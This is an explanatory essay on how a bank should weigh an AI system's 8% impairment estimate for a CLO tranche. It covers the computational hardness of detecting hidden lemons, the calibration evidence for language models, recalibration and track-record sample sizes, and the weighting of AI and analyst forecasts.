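The trap also fails if buyers can recognise the lemons, because they can then easily count them in each pool. The bank in the example is buying from one pool of 200 loans, and an AI system that studies all 200 borrowers may remove much of the seller's advantage. The danger is greater for a buyer who trusts that the loans are well mixed and doesn't examine each one.

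### Whether the hardness assumption still stands

Nobody has proved that the clusters are hard to find. Arora and colleagues rely on the densest subgraph assumption, which is that, for certain cluster sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random pattern from one with a planted cluster noticeably better than by guessing. (A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) They chose almost the strongest version of the assumption consistent with known algorithms, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would reduce the harm.

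The AI results of October 2026 refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that OpenAI's algorithm beats exponential time but is still far from polynomial. The algorithm also provides no faster way to solve some other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

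The densest subgraph assumption survives this refutation because it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms and concerns randomly generated patterns, whereas the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned the hardest cases of 3-SAT. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) likewise treats the Exponential Time Hypothesis as separate from the planted clique hypothesis, a close relative of the densest subgraph assumption.

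A planted clique is a hidden group in which every member connects to every other. In a random network of a million points, a group slightly larger than 40 would be detectable in principle. But according to the conjecture in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find one much smaller than about 1,000. For planted dense clusters, Bresler and Jiang (2023) cite proofs that two broad families of algorithms cannot beat a conjectured limit of this sort. Those proofs are decent evidence for the limit, though a cleverer algorithm outside both families might beat it.

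The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results from an unreleased OpenAI model up to 7 October, has no entry on planted cliques or densest subgraphs, although it includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Whether P equals NP also remains open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted in December. A proof that they are equal would break the assumption, because polynomial-time algorithms could then find the clusters, but the assumption would still be unproven if they were shown to differ, since the random cases might still be easy.

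A bank can therefore reasonably treat the assumption as unbroken, but with less confidence than a year ago. After Anthropic's AI found a theoretical weakness in a form of encryption in November, the MIT researcher Yael Tauman Kalai urged colleagues to think hard about the assumptions they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* Although a broken assumption is bad news for cryptographers, breaking this one would help CDO buyers catch dishonest sellers.

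### Contracts that leave nowhere to hide

Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, avoids the search for dense clusters. Checking an arbitrary pattern for them is hard, but mathematicians can construct patterns, called expander graphs, that provably have none. If the seller has to use one of these, the buyer only needs to confirm that the seller followed it.

Suppose each loan appears in 20 of several thousand CDOs, so that 100 lemons fill 2,000 places. In a good enough expander, those places fall in at least 1,900 different CDOs. That leaves at most 100 places for second or third lemons, so at least 1,800 CDOs hold exactly one. The seller can still choose which loans go where, but cannot concentrate the lemons much. Zuckerman proves that the seller's placement can then shift at most a tenth of the value that the simplest bound would allow. The proof covers every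 tranche and lets all the loans depend on the same economy, which makes it more realistic than the model of independent loans that Zuckerman was responding to.

The design does not improve the quality of the loans, so if every loan is a lemon, the buyer loses however fair the pattern is. It also works only if each loan appears in relatively few of the deals. Zuckerman suggests that regulators might require such patterns or that sellers might adopt them to attract buyers. Such patterns would be awkward for CLOs, whose managers trade loans during the life of the deal.

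Contract design also affects how well anyone can predict a crisis. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) studies how losses spread among banks that owe each other money. With ordinary debts, a computer can quickly work out how much each bank can pay. If the banks also hold credit default swaps, which pay out when another bank defaults, even deciding whether a consistent set of payments exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. If banks may hold swaps only on debt they own, a simple algorithm can approximate the payments efficiently.

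### Claims to disbelieve

The bank should disbelieve any AI system, analyst or rating agency that says its mezzanine tranche is 99.9% safe. If one in five comparable tranches fails, that claim requires the assessor to be 250 times as likely to approve a sound tranche as one that will fail. Under the bell-curve model, an assessor with an AUC of 0.90 can achieve this only by rejecting about 97% of sound tranches. A record with no failures would support the claim with 95% confidence only if it covered about 3,000 independent tranches, and tranches that go through the same recession are not independent.

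A claim of 99.99% can be true of a senior tranche with a large enough cushion, but only under certain assumptions about recoveries and correlation. If those assumptions aren't stated, the bank should disbelieve the claim. It should also disbelieve a claim that a seller's many CDOs contain no hidden concentration of lemons if that claim rests only on a computer search that found none. To believe it, a buyer needs either good information on the individual loans or a pattern that leaves the seller little room to cheat.

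The AI's 8% is a much more modest claim. If one in five comparable tranches fails, approving a group in which 8% fail takes a ratio of only 2.9, which is well within the reach of ordinary credit models. The figure is mathematically possible, so whether to believe it depends on how often events that the system rates at 8% actually happen.

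## How far to trust the machine's stated confidence

An AI system rarely gives only a percentage. Suppose the assessment of the bank's tranche ends with "8% chance of impairment, moderately confident". The break-even calculation uses only one probability, so the bank has to work out what "moderately confident" means and whether to adjust the 8% for it.

### What the confidence is about

"Moderately confident" describes the system's own answer, the 8% it gave for the tranche. The phrase might mean that the tranche will probably perform, or that a longer analysis would give a similar figure. It might also mean very little. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right.

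A model explicitly asked for the probability of an event may instead give its confidence in its own answer. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% on 299 of them. Only 40% of the outcomes were "yes", so if it had predicted "yes" all 299 times, it would have been right about 40% of the time. Its answers were right 65% of the time, so many of its figures must have been confidence in whichever answer it had picked. Nel scored them as probabilities of "yes" and reported an average error of about 40 percentage points. Read as confidence in the model's own answers, they average 80% against 65% accuracy, a gap of only 15 points.

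A bank would notice this mix-up if the figure were 92%, but might miss it at 60%. It helps to ask for both the chance that the tranche performs and the chance that it is impaired, since the two should add up to 100%.

Verbal hedges cause more trouble. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but the order of the phrases often didn't match the order of the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Supplying the correct summary figures didn't fix this. Most of the models were small, but the test included GPT-5.4.

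Readers then add errors of their own. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that people attach very different probabilities to the same words. If one member of the bank's credit committee takes "moderately confident" to mean 60% and another 85%, they will disagree about the tranche without knowing why.

The bank can replace the phrase by asking what the doubt is about. In the example, it comes from the clause that the AI could not resolve. Suppose the AI puts the risk at 6% if the clause works in the mezzanine holder's favour and 11% if it doesn't, and gives the favourable reading a 60% chance. The figure for the decision is

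0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 11% = 8%.

Each percentage point of risk costs the bank the same amount, so a buyer who decides by expected value needs only this average. The spread around it matters more for deciding how much to buy. But the bank should check that the AI has averaged the two readings. If the AI had reported only the 6% and accounted for the other reading by adding "moderately confident", the stated risk would have been two points too low.

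### Calibration and discrimination

Even a clearly defined probability can be wrong. An assessor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event happens, and it discriminates well if it gives riskier tranches higher probabilities. An assessor can do one without the other.

Suppose a bank considers 100 tranches on the same terms as the one in the example. Of the 50 safer ones, four (8%) will fail, and of the 50 riskier ones, ten (20%) will. The bank buys €20m of every tranche with a stated risk below 15.8%.

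| Stated risk of the safer 50 | Stated risk of the riskier 50 | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Tranches bought | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | Yes | No | All 100 | +€17m |
| 4% | 10% | No | Yes | All 100 | +€17m |
| 8% | 20% | Yes | Yes | The safer 50 | +€37m |

The assessor in the second row separates the two groups, but the bank gains nothing from this because both figures are below break-even. Doubling the figures would make this assessor as good as the one in the third row. Rescaling can't help the assessor in the first row, which gives every tranche the same number.

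Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then had it try to resolve them. On the 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. The forecasts were still informative, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

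Some of that overconfidence probably comes from selection. The model chose these problems because it rated its chances highly, and the highest estimates tend to be too high. A similar problem arises when a bank asks an AI to search a hundred tranches for the safest few. The risk estimates for the chosen tranches will tend to be too low, even if the estimates are right on average across all hundred.

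### Tests on questions with known answers

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school admission test. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. If a 92% forecast that the tranche will perform were also nine points too high, the chance of impairment would be 17%, which is above the bank's break-even.

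The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended on difficulty. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science and reading questions but tended to be overconfident on the logic problems. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chances from US life tables. On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was only 9.6%. People show the same pattern, and the researchers think the most likely explanation is that accuracy drops faster than confidence as questions get harder.

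These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Even among them, the reasoning models had an average calibration error of only 3.7 points on the life-expectancy questions, compared with 15 for the others.

A newer test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also found large differences between models. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than the guesser would, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model and one of Google's newest.

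A recently released model is not necessarily well calibrated, and good results for one model don't carry over to another. The test was also easier than the bank's problem in one respect. Each question had four options, so a model with no relevant information could default to 25% confidence, but there is no such obvious default for a CLO tranche.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to credit analysis. It uses memos about invented companies and generates defaults from its own rule, so the exact chance of default can be calculated for each memo. In one example, a healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing had a 12.3% chance of defaulting within a year. Each of 16 models received 25 past memos with their outcomes, then estimated probabilities for new ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were closest to the true probabilities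 for credit.

Dai and colleagues also varied the number of past cases from 0 to 50 for two of the models. Both did better on the credit task with more cases, but on a similar task about whether a journal would accept a paper, more cases raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average error score from 0.20 to 0.41. On that measure, an estimate of 8% when the truth is 16% scores about 0.03. A bank that adds past deals to the prompt should therefore check whether they help. The test can't show how well any model understands real companies, because the researchers invented the rule that decides who defaults.

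### Tests on future events

On real events, the results range from poor to as good as professional forecasters. Nel's questions all resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Only one of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5, did better than forecasting the 40% base rate for every event. Unlike GPT-5.2, it used the whole scale, and its low forecasts are the most relevant here. It gave 68 events a chance below 20%, averaging 10%, and 13 of them (19%) happened. If the AI's 8% were too low by the same proportion, the true risk would be about 15%, almost exactly the break-even point.

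AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. Many of the best bots probably combine several models and searches, so a single answer from one model may be much worse.

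In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some of the questions also came with a market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI assessing the bank's tranche may have no recent price to start from.

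In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested calibration in a different setting. They had panels of five AI "experts", each with its own persona, estimate how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each estimate, the researchers hid one agent's success rate and supplied the results of the others. The two frontier models had excellent calibration, with errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates on two of the three sets were no longer usefully related to the true rates. The panels' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set.

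### Which test resembles the tranche

Access to good comparison data explains much of the difference between these results. Lorenz and Fritz's panels had data on how similar agents had performed and only had to place one more among them, while Khaitan and colleagues' model had to estimate its chances on problems nobody had solved, with no record of similar attempts. The time horizon also matters. Metaculus's spring contest used questions that resolved within a few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

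The bank's 8% depends on both kinds of estimate. The first is how the tranche would do in a given bad period, which depends on the contract and the loans, and an AI can compare these with plenty of other deals. The second is the chance of a bad period, which largely determines the 8%. Because the historical record is so short, estimating that chance is more like Lorenz and Fritz's test without the names. Good calibration on the first estimate therefore does little to protect the bank.

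The bank's five-year horizon is also much longer than those in any of the forecasting contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Even the best people, then, become much less accurate further ahead, and five years is about six times as long as 300 days. Lorenz and Fritz also found some of their largest disagreements between AI and human panels on long-range estimates.

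The contests show that a good AI system is worth consulting alongside a professional. But nobody has tested such systems on enough rare five-year credit events to know whether the events they give an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

An overconfident forecast is too far from the typical rate, in either direction, so raising the AI's estimate to be safe could make it less accurate. On Kalshi, 40% of events happened, so low forecasts were often too low. If the past default rate of about 2% for BB tranches is still typical for tranches like the bank's, an overconfident forecast of 8% is too high. It would be too low only if the coming years were much worse than the record. The bank needs data on actual outcomes to know whether to raise or lower the AI's estimates.

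### Correcting the estimate with past cases

Recalibration means comparing the system's past probabilities with actual outcomes and using the difference to adjust new ones. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that does this with a fitted S-shaped curve, which corrects each raw default probability without changing the ranking of borrowers.

A common version works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the corrected one, then

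ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

The past cases determine *a* and *b*. Changing *a* moves every estimate up or down, while a *b* below 1 makes the estimates less extreme. Suppose the actual odds of impairment in past cases were twice the odds the AI stated, at every level of risk. Then *b* is 1 and *a* is ln 2, or about 0.69. The AI's 8% estimate becomes 14.8%. Buying is still worthwhile, but its expected value falls from €0.74m to €0.09m.

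*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that two older models' risk scores, across 31 datasets, were often consistently too high or consistently too low. A simple shift can fix this, but other models need a different correction at each end of the scale. A forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) was nearly calibrated below 50%, but its 93% forecasts were right only 70% of the time. A correction fitted to its high forecasts would make an 8% forecast worse.

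The researchers also got better-calibrated probabilities from the same model by reading its internal activity, which suggests that a model's stated confidence can be unreliable even when the model contains better information. A bank that rents a commercial system usually can't look inside it, so it has to rely on past cases.

Any correction applies only to the version of the system that produced those cases. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates to commercial models can change their calibration, and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields. A correction based on consumer loans might therefore be useless for CLOs.

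### How many cases it takes

Suppose the AI has rated 100 tranches as very safe and none has failed. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of no failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. So a perfect record over 100 cases can't rule out a true rate just under 3% at the usual 95% level.

This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. If their correlation is only 0.05, the earlier formula for effective sample size reduces the 100 cases to about 17. Seventeen cases without a failure are compatible with a true rate of about 16%, so a record of no failures in calm years might not even show that the tranches were worth buying.

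The bank mainly wants to know whether tranches rated at 8% fail at about that rate or closer to 16%, the rate at which buying stops being profitable. Telling the two apart takes about 90 resolved cases. The bank could reject the 8% estimate if 12 or more of the 90 tranches had failed. With this rule, it would reject a correct estimate about 5% of the time and detect a true rate of 16% about 80% of the time. Larger errors take fewer cases to detect, and fewer than 20 would usually reveal a true rate of 30%.

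All ninety must be tranches that the AI rated near 8% and whose five years are over. A bank that rated 30 such tranches a year would take three years to collect them and another five to learn how the last ones turned out. By then it would have replaced the AI system several times. Fitting one curve to ratings at all levels uses more of the data, but the wait is just as long.

A short record can also make a good system look bad. Dai and colleagues found that even the true probabilities showed some calibration error at every sample size they tried. With 25 cases and a true risk of 8%, the observed failure rate has about a one-in-four chance of being either zero or at least 16%.

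### What to do with fewer cases

A bank with a short record should use a wider range. If two of 25 tranches rated near 8% have failed, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 26%. The bank should calculate this range from outcomes rather than ask the AI for it, because the ranges in Lorenz and Fritz's test often missed the true value.

The bank can also use evidence from similar instruments. Suppose the same system has put the risk of failure near 8% for many European CLO tranches, and 15% of them failed. These deals differ somewhat from the bank's, so it might count them as only 20 cases, three of which failed. Adding its own two failures in 25 gives five in 45, or 11.1%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 22%. At an 11.1% failure rate, buying has an expected value of about €0.44m. The choice of 20 is a judgment, so the bank should try other numbers. Counting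 the European deals as 100 cases raises the estimate to 13.6%, which is still below the break-even rate.

A bank can test the AI on past deals without waiting for outcomes, but the AI may already have seen them. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In feature leakage, the input contains information from after the decision date, such as a 2021 report in the file for a 2019 purchase. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome in training. Hindustan Times reports that some forecasting companies test their systems on past questions using snapshots of old data. Snapshots prevent feature leakage, but the model may still have learned the outcomes in training.

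Removing the names of the deal and its borrowers makes the outcome harder for the model to recognise. But the names also carry legitimate information, and Lorenz and Fritz's estimates became much less accurate without them, so an anonymous test may make the model look worse than it is. Testing only on outcomes from after the model's training data ends works well for short forecasts, but less well for a five-year investment, because the model may have read about the first four and a half years.

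The best compromise is probably to test the model's shorter-term forecasts on live deals, such as whether a rating agency will downgrade a tranche within six months. The bank would soon know the outcomes, and they can't have been in the model's training data. Good calibration on downgrades wouldn't prove the 8% is right, but poor calibration would be a strong reason to distrust it.

The bank should show its credit committee the evidence behind its final figure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that people may trust a precise number too much, even when a system is well calibrated on average. The committee learns far more from "11%, plausibly 4% to 22%, from 25 of our own cases and some European ones" than from "8%, moderately confident". A bank with no record has no basis for changing the 8%, so it should keep the figure and label it as untested.

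## Weighing the machine's estimate against the analyst's own

A bank can't test the AI's 8%, and nobody has tested the analyst's 20% either. The bank may still want to fall back on the analyst's estimate, because the analyst has years of experience and most people find it easier to trust a colleague than a machine.

### The parity argument

Nobody can confirm either the AI's estimate or the analyst's before the offer closes, so the lack of confirmation isn't a reason to ignore only the AI's. To choose between them, the bank has to look for some other difference. This parity argument doesn't favour the AI either, but it means the bank can't assume that the analyst's figure is the safe one to use when in doubt.

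A better track record would be such a difference. The analyst has worked on these deals for years, but probably with little feedback, because defaults are rare. At the default rate of CLO tranches since 2010, an analyst who had followed 200 of them would have about a 75% chance of never having seen a default. Testing a person's forecasts also takes as many resolved cases as testing a machine's. The analyst has probably learned a lot about contracts and managers, but very little about whether a 20% forecast should have been 10%.

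Private information is a better reason to listen to the analyst, who may know how this CLO's manager treated mezzanine holders in an earlier deal. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that an AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes similar evidence from a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When researchers gave a model extra details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, it got better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting the decisions of judges who had done worse than the algorithm. The better judges were apparently using the extra details. The AI may have its own information advantage, though, if it has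 read hundreds of pages that the analyst only skimmed.

The bank also needs to know whether the two estimates are independent. If the analyst and the AI both learned from the same rating histories, they may miss the same danger, and their agreement would mean little. A bank that uses one AI system for every purchase will also repeat that system's mistakes across deals, while five analysts will make somewhat different ones. Human judgment therefore has an advantage across the whole portfolio, and the bank can hold an analyst responsible, but neither fact makes the 20% estimate more accurate for this tranche.

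### Recording both estimates before comparing them

The bank can get more out of the two estimates if it collects them in the right order:

1. The analyst reads the deal and writes down a probability, with reasons, before seeing the AI's assessment.
2. The AI lists its own reasons, including the assumption that affects its estimate most.
3. A colleague compares the two lists. If they differ on a fact, the colleague looks it up, and whoever had it wrong redoes the estimate.
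4. The bank combines the estimates only after this, so that it is averaging judgments and not mistakes.

In the example, the lists would show that the two estimates differ almost entirely in the chance of a bad period. The credit committee would then know it is choosing between two views of how often credit crises happen, and could ask what evidence and assumptions support each one.

In a field experiment on loan applications, described in *The Power of Disagreement* (2026) by Tian Lu and colleagues, human evaluators made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The final decisions were better than those of either the people or the algorithm alone, but this doesn't prove that the order was the reason. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) randomly varied whether loan specialists stated their own estimate before seeing the AI's signal,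 and found that it made no systematic difference. The worry that people will drift towards the machine's number may therefore be exaggerated, at least for quick decisions on consumer loans.

Having the analyst forecast before seeing the AI's estimate is still useful, because the bank needs a separate record of the analyst's forecasts to measure how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap with the AI's. It needs both measurements to choose how much weight to give each estimate.

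### Choosing the weights

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two unbiased forecasts so that the combined forecast has the smallest possible error variance. The weights depend on the typical size of each forecaster's errors and on the correlation between them.

The method works better with log-odds, the scale used earlier for recalibration, than with percentages. An 8% estimate can be too high by at most 8 percentage points but too low by as many as 92. In log-odds, an estimate of twice the true odds is off by the same amount as an estimate of half the true odds.

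Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds and the analyst's 0.9. The AI's odds are then typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8, and the analyst's by about 2.5. Suppose also that the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If *m* is the size of the machine's errors, *h* the size of the human's and ρ the correlation, the AI's weight is

(*h*² − ρ*mh*) ÷ (*m*² + *h*² − 2ρ*mh*) = (0.81 − 0.27) ÷ (0.36 + 0.81 − 0.54) = 0.86.

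The analyst gets the other 14%. The log-odds of 8% are −2.44 and those of 20% are −1.39, so the combined figure is

0.86 × (−2.44) + 0.14 × (−1.39) = −2.29,

which converts back to a probability of about 9%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| AI's error | Analyst's error | Correlation | Analyst's weight | Combined risk | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 31% | 10.7% | +€0.48m |
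| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14% | 9.2% | +€0.63m |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0% | 8.0% | +€0.74m |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 12.8% | +€0.28m |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 86% | 17.7% | −€0.18m |

The analyst's estimate loses most of its value as a second opinion when its errors are correlated with the AI's. Combining the two estimates would reduce the typical error from the AI's 0.60 to 0.50 if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 0.59.

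The analyst's view deserves no weight when the correlation reaches *m* ÷ *h*, or 0.67 in this case, because the analyst is then repeating the AI's errors and adding others. At higher correlations the formula gives the analyst a negative weight. For example, a correlation of 0.8 would turn the AI's 8% and the analyst's 20% into a combined estimate of about 6%. The analyst is assumed to exaggerate an error that the AI shares, so the truth probably lies on the other side of the AI's figure. This is mathematically sound, but it relies far too heavily on a rough guess about a correlation, so the bank should not let the analyst's weight fall below zero.

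The committee can decide without knowing the exact weights, because the decision is the same whether the AI deserves 86% or 60%. The combined risk reaches break-even only if the analyst gets about 73% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, this would require the AI's typical error to be about 27% larger than the analyst's. The bank should decline only if it has good reason to think the analyst is clearly the better forecaster.

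If neither the AI nor the analyst has a track record, the bank can take the simple average of their estimates, which is 14%. (Averaging in log-odds gives 12.8%.) Buying is still worthwhile at 14%, but its expected value is only €0.17m. Equal weighting suits a bank that doesn't know which estimate is more accurate, because it adds little error even when other weights would be better. For example, if the typical errors in log-odds are 0.6 for the AI and 0.9 for the analyst, with a correlation of 0.5, equal weights give a typical error of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best weights, which put 86% on the AI. But if the bank gives the AI 86% of the weight and the analyst is in fact the one with the smaller errors, the typical error is 0.82.

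To improve on an average of the AI's and the analyst's estimates, a bank can have both make the same six-month downgrade forecasts, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from both sets of log-odds. The coefficients show how much each forecaster adds once the other's forecast is known. If the analyst's coefficient is near zero after a few hundred cases, the analyst is adding almost nothing on downgrades and may not be adding much on impairment either.

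### When one fact outweighs the formula

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described an exception to statistical prediction. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema on a given night, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula's prediction.

Something similar could happen with the tranche. Suppose the trustee, the firm that keeps the deal's records, tells the analyst that the loan tape lists 15 loans twice. The pool then holds €370m of loans instead of €400m, and the cushion beneath the tranche falls from €59m to €29m. The tranche would lose principal after 40 defaults instead of 80, which could happen even in a calm period. Under the AI's assumptions, the chance of impairment rises from 8% to about 17%, and buying would lose the bank about €0.14m on average. The bank no longer needs to decide how much weight to give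 the 8%, because that estimate was based on the wrong pool.

The bank should give this fact to the AI and rerun the estimate, so that everyone can see how much it changes, rather than let the analyst use the fact to argue for more weight on the 20%. Rerunning the estimate also separates facts from feelings. An analyst who thinks the market looks a lot like 2007 may be right, but that impression isn't information the AI lacked. The analyst's 20% already includes it, so adding it now would count it twice.

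### How people and algorithms have done in lending

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When the person alone was more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems in them are old, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that combining two opinions always improves on using one.

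Lending experiments show more about when a person helps. In the largest, reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), one of the ten largest US car lenders randomly assigned about two million loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. About 140,000 became loans. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable, a rise of 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%, and their default rate was 6.8% lower, a fall of 1.6 points.

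Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complicated ones. Many bankers would expect the opposite, since they think judgment matters most in complicated cases. Some of the difference came from incentives, however. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, so underwriters who wanted to win the business had a reason to approve loans just below that line, even ones they may have known were risky. Among those loans, the algorithm's default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower.

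Dreyfuss and Hoong tested what happens when people see an algorithm's score but make the decision themselves. They recruited 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to make 7,450 decisions on real past applications. The AI had all the information the specialists could see, and their judgment added nothing to its score.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approving everyone | 66% |
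| Specialists alone | 68% |
| Specialists who saw the AI's full score | 70% |
| Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The specialists did better with less information because they had been giving too much weight to their own opinion. Scores of 51% and 95% both became a plain "yes", which the specialists were more willing to follow than a percentage. The cut-off mattered, since yes-or-no signals set at 30% or 70% were no better than no AI.

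One possible cause is correlation neglect, or treating two overlapping opinions as if they were independent. In the CLO example, a committee that wrongly assumed no correlation would give the analyst 31% of the weight instead of 14%. The bank could copy the experiment by telling the analyst only that the AI's estimate is below 15.8%. This might help if the analyst makes the final decision alone, but it is less useful for a committee that combines two recorded estimates, because "below 15.8%" can't be averaged with 20%.

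People did better when they had information that the algorithm lacked. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sold on credit and used an algorithm to set their customers' credit limits. Half of the companies, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust each recommended limit. They used it to make many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the other companies'.

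The improvement came mainly from private borrowers with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that were on social media. When several lenders were competing for the same borrower, the slider led to more late payments, although the companies that had it also won more orders. These details deserve some caution because the researchers hadn't registered the subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the algorithm. The general pattern still makes sense, since a supplier who talks to a small customer every week can learn things that aren't in any database.

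In *The Power of Disagreement*, most of the improvement came from a small number of decisions to override the algorithm's recommendation. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. Evaluators helped most when they noticed that its reasons contradicted each other, and too much disagreement made the decisions worse. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this research, showing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators who had plenty of information about the applicant but hurt those who had little. People apparently need enough information of their own to judge whether the algorithm's reasons are good.

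W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports a related experiment at a Chinese microlender. Evaluators with about 70 pieces of information on each applicant had a default rate of 10.6%, compared with 5.2% for the AI alone and 3.1% for evaluators who also saw the AI's reasons. These figures are impressive, but default rates alone don't show how many good borrowers the evaluators turned away.

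The gains look much smaller in everyday business. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender. The AI recommended terms for each loan, then an officer met the borrower online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The officers' changes increased profit by an average of 0.2% of the loan amount but reduced it on about 43% of the loans.

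Even the small average gain is uncertain. The researchers had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, and they assumed borrowers would have been equally likely to default on those terms. The officers also approved credit lines 27% larger on average than the AI recommended, and loan size accounted for most of the difference in profit. Some of the officers' apparent skill may just be a willingness to lend more in a year when few borrowers defaulted.

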